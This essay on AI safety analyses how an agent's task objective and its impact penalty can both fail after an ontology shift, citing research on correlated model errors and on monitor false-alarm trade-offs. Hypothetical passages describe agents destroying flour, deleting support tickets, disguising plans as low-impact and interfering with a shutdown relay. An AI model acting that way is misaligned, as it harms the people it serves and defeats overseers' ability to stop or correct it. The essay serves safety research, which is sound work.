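When harmful revisions to an agent's model are rare, even a very good alarm can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose an agent revises its model 10,000 times a month and one of those revisions is harmful. An alarm that catches 99% of harmful revisions and goes off for only 1% of the others will produce about 100 false alarms a month and usually one real one. If the operators raise the threshold to cut the false alarms to a manageable five, they will probably also miss more harmful revisions.

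### Consistency and diligence

Kummerfeld and Danks (2013), in *Model Change and Methodological Virtues in Scientific Inference*, proved that a related trade-off is unavoidable for a large class of learning methods. In their cases, the world changes while the scientists' concepts stay the same, but an agent that keeps learning and anyone who monitors it face the same problem.

The main example is the collapse of the cod fishery off Newfoundland and Labrador in 1992. Scientists couldn't count the fish directly, so they mostly estimated them from what fishermen caught for a given amount of effort. They divided this catch by a number called the catchability coefficient, which they assumed was constant for any particular fish population. In an invented example, a boat catches 10 tonnes a day and the coefficient is 0.1, so there are 100 tonnes of fish. If better equipment doubles the coefficient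 to 0.2, the same catch means there are only 50 tonnes, but scientists still using 0.1 would estimate 100.

The real formula worked well from 1962 to 1974. Then fishermen got new technology and came to know the area better, and the shrinking cod population gathered in dense pockets where it was easy to catch. Officials still used the old formula to set quotas in the 1980s, and less than 1% of the original population now remains. Two scientific surveys had contradicted the estimates, but the scientists were unsure how to reconcile them and took the average. An agent that averages two versions of its penalty could lose a warning in the same way.

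Kummerfeld and Danks compare two properties a learning method can have. A method is *consistent* if, while the truth stays the same, the probability that its answer falls within any given margin of the truth approaches 1 as data accumulate. Statisticians regard this as close to a minimum requirement. A method is *diligent* if, after the truth changes, a fixed amount of new data gives it some definite chance of finding the new truth. That amount may depend on what changed, but not on how much old data the method has seen.

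Their example is a method that estimates the average of a measurement. In a version with numbers added, the true average jumps from 0 to 10, and individual measurements typically differ from it by 5. We want to know how many new measurements the method needs before its estimate reaches about 9.

| Method | Needed after 1,000 old measurements | Needed after 1,000,000 old measurements | Typical error if nothing ever changes |
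|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all measurements | 9,000 | 9,000,000 | Shrinks towards 0 |
| Average of the last 100 | 90 | 90 | Stays at about 0.5 |

Kummerfeld and Danks prove that, except in special cases, no statistical method can be both consistent (settling on the right answer if nothing changes) and diligent (responding to a real change however long it has been learning). Suppose a method changes its answer whenever it sees a certain run of 100 surprising measurements, however long it has been learning. Even if nothing changes, chance will occasionally produce such a run, so the method will keep abandoning the right answer. A method that does settle has to give such runs less and less weight, so it will also discount them when a real change causes them.

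In special cases, some observation would be impossible unless the truth had changed. If a process is deterministic and the measurements have no error, one result that contradicts the old truth proves that it has changed. A consistent method can also have a weaker property, "responsiveness", which means it eventually catches up with any change but may take longer the more old data it has.

For an agent, the delay would affect both the objective and the penalty, since they depend on the same predictions. Suppose a storeroom robot has moved a million sacks without tearing one, and the bakery's supplier then switches to thin paper sacks, half of which tear. After 50 of the next 100 sacks have torn, an average over the robot's whole history gives a tear probability of about 0.005%. If the penalty for a torn sack is 20 points, the robot calculates an expected penalty of 0.001 points for moving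 a sack, when the correct figure is 10. It also overestimates how many sacks it will deliver intact. An average over the last 100 sacks would give the right penalty, but it would overreact to runs of bad luck when the tear rate is stable.

Engineers who watch for changes of concept have a similar choice. They might regularly compare the agent's penalties with what the staff call damage, and treat a change in that relationship as a sign that the agent's concepts have changed. A monitor that relies on all past comparisons will respond slowly after years of good agreement. One that uses only recent comparisons will keep producing false alarms indefinitely. If it runs one independent check an hour and reports any result more than three standard deviations from normal, chance alone will set it off about once every 15 days. Using a slow method for ordinary decisions and a fast one for alarms may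 be sensible, but the theorem still applies, because the two methods and the rule that decides between them form one larger method.

Kummerfeld and Danks suggest that the harm each error would do can determine which kind of method to use. That favours diligence where a missed change could be catastrophic and a false alarm wastes an afternoon, and consistency where each false alarm stops something important, such as a hospital's ventilation.

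Adding the cause of the change to the model also avoids the trade-off. If fishery scientists had tracked fishing technology, a stable model would have accounted for the change in catchability. Kummerfeld and Danks warn that this requires knowing which factor matters and collecting data about it. Engineers have an advantage over fishery scientists because they can record when they retrain an agent and discard old comparisons at that point. The advantage is smaller if the agent adjusts itself slightly after every observation.

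A change in the true model doesn't always change the data, and neither does a change in an agent's concepts. When the storeroom agent merged its concepts of flour and dust, it still predicted how powder moves as well as before, so a monitor that checked only prediction errors would have missed the change, whether it was consistent or diligent. A direct check for a missing variable is closer to the special cases, since it only has to establish whether "flour" is on the agent's list of variables.

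### Predicting what people would object to

A commenter under Arbital's entry on low impact proposed doing without a formula for impact. The agent would learn to predict whether a person, if asked, would call a change to some variable problematic, and it would avoid changes it expected the person to call problematic. If it predicted badly, it would have a long list of variables the person *might* object to changing. The commenter hoped that an agent would still behave well if it responded properly to this uncertainty. If so, an agent confused by new concepts would become more careful by default.

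The commenter also argued that such an agent should do at least as well as one with an impact measure. Suppose the agent can't learn which changes are important but can learn which are big, and that 1% of big changes are important. It can still predict a 1% chance of an objection to any big change, and a reasonable learner shouldn't do worse than that. If that chance is enough to make it ask, it will ask about every big change. The commenter thought that learning had a much better track record than working things out by hand, and doubted that low impact would ever have a clean theoretical definition.

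Arbital has a similar comment about the instruction to paint all cars pink. The agent would treat the instruction as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve of. A person would reject plans with huge side effects, and the agent would learn from the rejections.

Yudkowsky, who wrote the entry, replied that people can check only so much. He imagined ten checkers who can each do four detailed checks and forty quick ones a day, or 440 in total. If the agent notices a possible catastrophe but ranks it 1,000th among its concerns, nobody will look at it. He expected a procedure strict enough to catch disasters to produce a huge number of false positives, because the AI wouldn't have the information or the ability to tell them from real dangers. By his reckoning, caution under uncertainty provides safety only while the list of uncertain things is short, and a change of concepts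 could suddenly make it much longer.

He also worried that a network trained on labelled examples might flag dangerous changes by some peculiar rule, then fail the next time the agent gained new options, as an image classifier can fail on certain patterns of static. If people understood the core of "low impact", they could check which rule the agent had learned. The commenter had anticipated part of this, and worried most about a weak agent with dumb plans becoming a smarter one with cleverer plans, where the cleverness might include making a plan *look* low-impact. The commenter also recognised that a learner might prefer a strategy that worked better than "big changes might be important" in simple environments but worse elsewhere.

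In the storeroom example, the proposal can fail without any sign of uncertainty. Suppose 95% of the manager's past answers were about dust, which she never minded losing, and 5% were about flour, which she always minded losing. After dust and flour merge into one category, fine powder, the agent predicts a 5% chance that she will object to any plan that removes it. If the penalty for a plan she is certain to object to is 100 points, the penalty for each of these plans is 5. The careful plan's score drops from 10 to 5 and the reckless plan's from 15 to 10, so the agent hoses out the storeroom. Its 5% prediction is accurate on average, so it has no reason to doubt it.

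But the proposal also makes this merger less likely, because an agent that has to predict the manager's answers has a reason to distinguish flour from dust. This seems to me the best argument for the proposal. The benefit depends on the manager having answered enough questions about flour, and it doesn't protect things she was never asked about.

Predicting a person's answers instead of asking for them may also make the change harder to notice. In another exchange, Yudkowsky (2015) considered the claim that a system which predicts a person's answers can fail catastrophically only if a prediction is wrong or if a system that really asked would have failed too. He agreed, "so long as nothing goes wrong". A person who has not been through the last 99 questions may answer the next one differently from a person who has. During a change of concepts, answering those earlier questions could have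 shown the person that the agent had started to use a word strangely.

### What a safe stop would require

Asking works only if the question includes the relevant distinction. The storeroom agent might ask, "May I wash the fine powder out of the storeroom?" The manager, thinking of dust, says yes, and the agent washes away the flour, even though it noticed its uncertainty, asked the right person and obeyed her answer. A photograph of the sacks or a list of the motor commands would be a better basis for the question, because neither depends on the merged concept of "fine powder".

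Stopping is harder than it seems for an agent that stops because it has a *goal* of stopping, since it needs a concept of being off. Arbital treats this as a low-impact problem of its own. A "shutdown utility function" is supposed to make an AI switch itself off harmlessly, without first building another agent that takes over all available matter to make sure the AI never comes back on. Ruling that out requires a measure of side effects, but the agent is stopping because it no longer has one it can trust.

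Engineers can define a stop without using the agent's concepts, for example as a relay that cuts the power however the agent represents electricity. A capable agent may still have reasons to interfere with the relay. Engineers can't define "harmless" the same way, because whether a stop is harmless depends on what the agent was doing. Cutting the power to a robot that is dusting a shelf is harmless, but if an agent has released self-replicating nanomachines to paint cars pink, the nanomachines will keep running after the agent is shut off.

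Arbital's proposed remedy is the abortable plan, which the agent designs from the start so that people can interrupt it. The nanomachines would each have a quiet self-destruct function, inherited by every copy, and the half-finished job and the abort together would have as little impact as possible. The hard judgement at least comes earlier, because the agent has to work out a harmless way to stop before it starts, while its concept of harm may still be sound. Engineers can then store the result as a fixed signal that needs no interpretation later.

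However, the stored signal can go out of date. An abort procedure for the archive, written before anyone in the story knew about oxygen, might require the agent to close the vents and hold the pressure steady. Stopping this way is safe if the room contains air, but if the agent has already begun to pump in nitrogen, it seals the archivist in with the gas.

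## How strongly the two failures are linked

If nobody notices the change of concepts, the impact penalty may be the only thing left to restrain an agent whose objective has broken. The penalty's overall failure rate is a poor guide to how well it will do this, because that rate mostly reflects situations where the objective works and the penalty isn't needed. The relevant figure is how often the penalty fails once the objective has failed.

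### A calculation with invented numbers

Say that an agent has a 10% chance of an ontology shift in its first year. After a shift, its objective and its penalty each fail with probability 0.8. Without a shift, each fails with probability 0.05. Once we know whether a shift has happened, the failure of one term tells us nothing more about the other. All these numbers are invented. They give

each term fails: 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.125

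both terms fail: 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.066

The impact penalty and the task objective each fail in 12.5% of cases, and both fail in 6.6%. If the failures were independent, both would fail in only 1.6%. The penalty fails in 53% of the cases where the objective has failed, so it works slightly less than half the time when the agent needs it.

Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure, because a single event defeats both safeguards. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, separates the chance q_cc that a common cause defeats two safeguards from the chances q₁ and q₂ that each fails by itself. The chance that both fail is q_cc + (1 − q_cc) · q₁ · q₂. If each safeguard fails by itself once in 1,000 times and the common cause occurs once in 10,000, the common cause accounts for 99% of joint failures.

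Designers may be able to make the penalty less likely to fail than the objective. The next table keeps the objective's failure rate after a shift at 0.8 and varies only the penalty's.

| Penalty's failure rate after a shift | Penalty's failure rate overall | Both terms fail | Penalty fails when the objective has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12.5% | 6.6% | 53% |
| 0.4 | 8.5% | 3.4% | 27% |
| 0.2 | 6.5% | 1.8% | 15% |
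| 0.05 | 5% | 0.6% | 5% |

Halving the penalty's failure rate after a shift nearly halves the number of joint failures, while reducing its failure rate in ordinary conditions has almost no effect on that number. Even if testing eliminated every penalty failure without a shift, the penalty would still fail in 51% of the cases where the objective had failed. A crude penalty that failed 30% of the time, with or without a shift, would be a better backstop, even though it would fail more than twice as often overall.

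A low correlation isn't reassuring by itself. If the agent keeps learning long enough, a shift may become practically certain. Each term then fails 80% of the time and both fail 64% of the time, as they would if the failures were independent. The penalty therefore works in only a fifth of the cases where the objective fails.

The assumption that the two terms fail independently after a shift is also doubtful, since in the storeroom a single merger of two concepts broke both terms. If the terms always failed after the same shifts, the 53% would rise to 66%.

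### What an objective and a penalty share

*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* recommends that two protection channels use different physical observables, technologies, signal paths or power sources. An AI agent's objective and penalty can share concepts, a learned model, value estimates, training data and human labels. How much they share depends on the design.

| Objective | Penalty | What both depend on | What only the penalty depends on |
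|---|---|---|---|
| Number of diamonds | Movement of atoms | The variable "atom" and the model's predictions | A formula for distance |
| Number of diamonds | Coarse facts, such as share prices | The model's predictions | Fixed definitions of those facts |
| Paperclip counter | Burglar alarms | The model's predictions and the computer's input registers | The alarm sensors |
| Support tickets | Attainable utility | The model, the data behind it and often the method of estimating values | The auxiliary rewards |
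| Reward learned from people's ratings | Impact classifier learned from people's ratings | Learned features, and often the same examples and raters | The question that the raters answered |
| Written instructions | Written limits | One language model, with all its training data and human feedback | The wording of the limits |

Every pair in the table relies on one learned model. Designers could train a separate model for the penalty, but this can make the agent less safe. The support agent deleted the tickets because it planned with a new model while its penalty still used old value estimates. If both had used the old model, the agent wouldn't have known what the administrator session could do, and the outdated estimates would have been harmless. So it can be safer for the penalty and the objective to use the same model of what actions do, even though it is dangerous for them to share a concept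 that may disappear.

Turner warned against shared points of failure in his 2018 list of requirements for impact measures. A penalty that relies on learned values depends on what it is supposed to guard against, and Turner argued that it will be at least as wrong as those values. He added that a penalty that tracked human values very well would be unnecessary, because designers could invert it and use it as the objective. His later series, *Reframing Impact*, still presents an impact measure as a safeguard that works "without assuming anything about the objective".

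"At least as wrong" seems too strong. An agent might wrongly conclude that the bakery's manager prefers a tidy storeroom to a full one and still know that she would notice if the flour were gone. A penalty that relied only on the second fact would still work. But Turner's argument is much stronger for an ontology shift, because an agent that no longer distinguishes flour from dust can't represent either fact. The argument also shows a drawback of Krakovna and Armstrong's compromise, which is to include some information about human preferences in the penalty. That information could protect the widow's bathwater, but it would also make the penalty more likely to fail when the objective does. With the invented numbers, a penalty without such information could miss three harms in ten and still be the better backstop.

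A commenter under *Reframing Impact* proposed a measure that shares less with the task objective than any in the table. Designers list the plans that people might use without an AI, such as strategies for trading stocks, and give each a probability. The AI's impact is the largest factor by which it raises any of these probabilities, with a doubling counted as one bit. If one human plan in 1,000 would be disastrous, an AI limited to one bit would pick a disastrous plan at most twice in 1,000 times. A ten-bit limit would guarantee nothing in this case, because it allows a 1,024-fold increase.

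The measure compares plans, not outcomes, so it doesn't depend on the agent's world model as long as the plans are specified in a fixed form, such as programs or motor commands. Turner's objections to quantilizers, which also pick from a range of ordinary plans, apply here. Somebody has to supply that range and know that it's safe, and more of the plans may become catastrophic when a powerful agent carries them out.

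### Tasks and limits in ordinary language

Designers can also give a language-model agent both its task and its limits in ordinary language, such as "Clear the dust out of the storeroom, and don't damage anything the bakery needs." Neither the task nor the limits are then a formula that returns zero when a variable disappears. The limits can also describe the same sacks in several ways, as flour, as food and as something the bakery paid for, and the agent may lose one description but keep the others. But a single network interprets both the task and the limits, so retraining it can change how it interprets both at once.

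Two experiments suggest that a shared specification can lead separately written programs to fail together. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers separately write a missile-launch program from the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated this with 69 combinations of coding agent, language model and programming language. They ran the 48 programs that passed a first screening on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Ron and colleagues traced many of these failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

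They also combined the programs in groups of three that decided by majority vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed. This implies that the remaining groups averaged about 416 failures, more than the average single program, so redundancy hardly helped them.

Unlike the programs, which all did the same job, an objective and a penalty do different jobs. The closest parallel is an ambiguous word that matters to both the task and the limits. If "dust" comes to include flour, the agent will misread the task, and it may also decide that the bakery doesn't need the flour in its sacks.

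### Whether alignment techniques fail independently

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask the same question about alignment techniques in general. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time, as often as a single safeguard, if they always failed together. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in ability or an AI that only pretends to share its designers' goals. They judged each combination by argument, not experiment.

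Three of the cheapest techniques share nearly all their weaknesses. One trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, one uses an AI's ratings instead, and one has a weaker system supervise a stronger one. By Dung and Mai's count, five of the seven conditions could defeat all three. The most promising affordable pair was debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, in which engineers find and alter the internal activity that corresponds to a concept such as honesty. The pair's only clear shared weakness is that a system may generalise from its training in dangerous ways.

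Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one with common weaknesses. The crude penalty that beat the better-tested one is an example. They call their analysis exploratory, and some of its entries are questionable. For example, their table lists iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion between AIs, but their text says it may be prone to both.

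Dung and Mai didn't include impact penalties among their seven techniques or ontology shifts among their failure conditions. Their closest condition, dangerous generalisation, threatens six of the seven techniques. An ontology shift might also change which pairs of techniques look good. They mention that methods like representation engineering might fail if important behaviour isn't linked to stable internal representations, and an ontology shift can make those representations unstable. A list of shared weaknesses also can't show how likely a joint failure is, because it doesn't include how often each condition occurs.

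### How often different models make the same mistake

Designers could have a separate AI model, rather than the agent, apply the penalty, as Overman and Bayati do with their overseers. This would help most if different models made different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models. On the first leaderboard, the rate was about 13 percentage points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. If this holds for objectives and penalties, the link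 between the two failures will strengthen as models improve.

Kim and colleagues also had models grade other models. The graders overrated models weaker than themselves, because a grader that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading marks the wrong answer as right. An overseer that shared the agent's confusion about flour would approve the reckless plan for the same reason.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models had answered wrongly. On one of them, all 37 chose the same wrong answer. The paper traces some of the models' agreement on wrong answers to flaws in the test itself.

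Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, gave 38 models ten sets of test questions and scored each pair on shared errors, allowing for how tempting each wrong answer was. A score of 0 meant no more shared errors than chance, and 1 meant the maximum. They also measured how differently the models in each pair wrote, by testing how much one model's answers to unrelated, open-ended questions helped a program compress the other's, after correcting for how often each character appeared. The shared-error score averaged 0.167 for the most similar fifth of pairs and 0.086 for the least similar fifth, 48% lower. It barely changed with differences in the meaning of the answers (0.141 against 0.139). Designers who want an independent overseer could therefore be misled by a model that merely says different things. The comparison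 is observational, and Tieman and Markou haven't tested whether choosing dissimilar models makes a system safer.

Taking a majority vote among more models doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. An impact penalty could benefit from this more than a vote can, because it could use the strongest objection from any overseer, but this would cause many more false alarms.

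The evidence from forecasts is less consistent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to predict the answers to 568 questions about events, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. He suggests that overlapping training data, similar human feedback and similar architecture may explain the correlation, but he didn't separate their effects. The figure probably overstates how similar the models' reasoning is. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because they would make the same error each time.

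Spiro's Claude and Gemini models had an error correlation of 0.74. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which compared models on 62 tasks, a Claude and a Gemini model had a correlation of only 0.12, although most of the other models averaged 0.90 with one another. The studies used different models and different measures, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that designers would have to check an overseer's independence on the job it will do.

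None of these studies changed a model's concepts and then compared its objective with a penalty. They do show that an overseer from another company isn't necessarily independent. An objective and a penalty inside one agent share much more than two companies' models do, so their failures could be more strongly linked. But the link could also be weaker, because the models in these studies were answering the same question, while an objective and a penalty depend on answers to different questions. For example, a model can be wrong about what counts as dust but right about how much damage a burst pipe would do. The measured figures therefore can't replace the 53% in the invented example.

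### Whether a penalty could make the failure worse

*AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2025) argues that a safeguard can do harm by delaying a failure. Its example is a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but won't stop her from falling. If she gets it, the fall will kill her instead of breaking a few bones. By analogy, safety measures make things worse in expectation if an AI system is sure to fail eventually, failures get worse as systems become more powerful, and the measures let systems become more powerful before they fail.

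An impact penalty that works until an ontology shift fits this pattern well. The penalty keeps a weak agent out of trouble, so its engineers come to trust the agent and give it more power, and then the penalty fails. But Cappelen and colleagues make an exception for handles fixed to the rock, which they accept could be a great idea because they make a fall less likely and the climber can also grab them on the way down. An impact penalty is supposed to work like a handle by limiting the damage after the objective has failed, but it can't do that if it breaks along with the objective.

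Some invented numbers show how reliable a penalty has to be to be worth having. Without a penalty, an agent soon has a small accident that does 10 units of damage, and its engineers end the project. With a penalty, it works well for years until a shift breaks its objective. If the penalty holds, the shift leads to 5 units of damage. If the penalty fails too, and the agent has become only slightly more powerful, the damage is 20 units. The penalty is then worth having if it fails in fewer than a third of the shifts that break the objective. If the agent has become powerful enough to do 1,000 units of damage, the penalty has to fail in fewer than about one in 200 of those shifts. A failure rate of 53% is too high in both scenarios.

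Cappelen and colleagues consider the optimistic reply that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. They answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, that preventing harm takes much finer control than causing it, and that even a brief lapse would be disastrous once systems are powerful enough. Another objection is that the size of the first failure is the wrong thing to minimise. In their example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city. Saving the village makes the first successful attack larger, but saving it is obviously right. They agree that this defeats the argument when the later attacks will happen anyway, but deny that we can be sure later AI failures will.

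The assumption that an early accident would end the project also matters. Under a forum post of the abstract by Cappelen and colleagues, two commenters question the choice the paper offers. One objects that it overlooks the main safety measure that people such as Yudkowsky propose, which is to stop building more powerful AI. The other calls the argument excellent and admits that it applies to their own alignment methods, but points out that people seem to be rushing ahead even without any promising methods. If developers would carry on after a small accident, leaving out the penalty would only expose them to the later failures without its protection.

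In *Defending Alignment*, a reply to a related paper by Cappelen and others, Svarc (2025) argues that they haven't shown that extremely powerful AI systems will come into destructive conflict with humanity. If he is right, the assumption of certain failure loses much of its support.

The argument seems strongest against engineers who treat years of good behaviour as a reason to give an agent more power. It is much weaker if they give the agent more power only after the penalty has kept working through deliberate changes to the agent's concepts, because the penalty's record in ordinary work then no longer determines how much power the agent gets.

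### Measuring the link

Engineers could cause ontology shifts on purpose while an agent is too weak to do much damage. They might retrain many copies on finer or coarser descriptions of the same storeroom, have each copy score the same set of plans, and compare its rewards and penalties with people's judgements of what the plans would do.

With the invented failure rates, if 100 of 1,000 copies go through a shift, the objective would break in about 125 copies. The penalty would also break in about 66 of those (53%), compared with 16 if the failures were independent. Among the other 875 copies, the penalty would break in about 7%. A gap that wide would be good evidence of a strong link. If the two rates were close, the failures would be roughly independent, and if both were also low, the penalty would be a good backstop.

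The copies that went through a shift could also help explain the link. About 80 of the 100 would have a broken objective, and if the two terms failed independently, about 64 of those 80 would also have a broken penalty. If nearly all 80 do, the same lost concept probably breaks both terms in most cases. Engineers could check this by restoring one concept, such as "flour", and seeing whether both terms recover. If they do, a penalty that uses different concepts from the objective should weaken the link. If the number is closer to 64, using different concepts might not help, and designers would need a penalty that survives shifts better in general.

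The two failures could be dangerously linked even if averages over ordinary plans don't show it, because the agent picks the plan with the highest score. Engineers should therefore take the plans that the broken objective overrates most and check whether the penalty underrates them too. The results would be reassuring if the penalty still ranked these plans by the damage they do, and worrying if its errors were concentrated among them or if the overlap grew with more capable models, as Kim and colleagues found for wrong answers.

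Such tests cover only the changes that engineers know how to cause. The archive's designers could have tested what happens when an agent merges two powders, but not the effect of discovering oxygen, which no one yet knew about.
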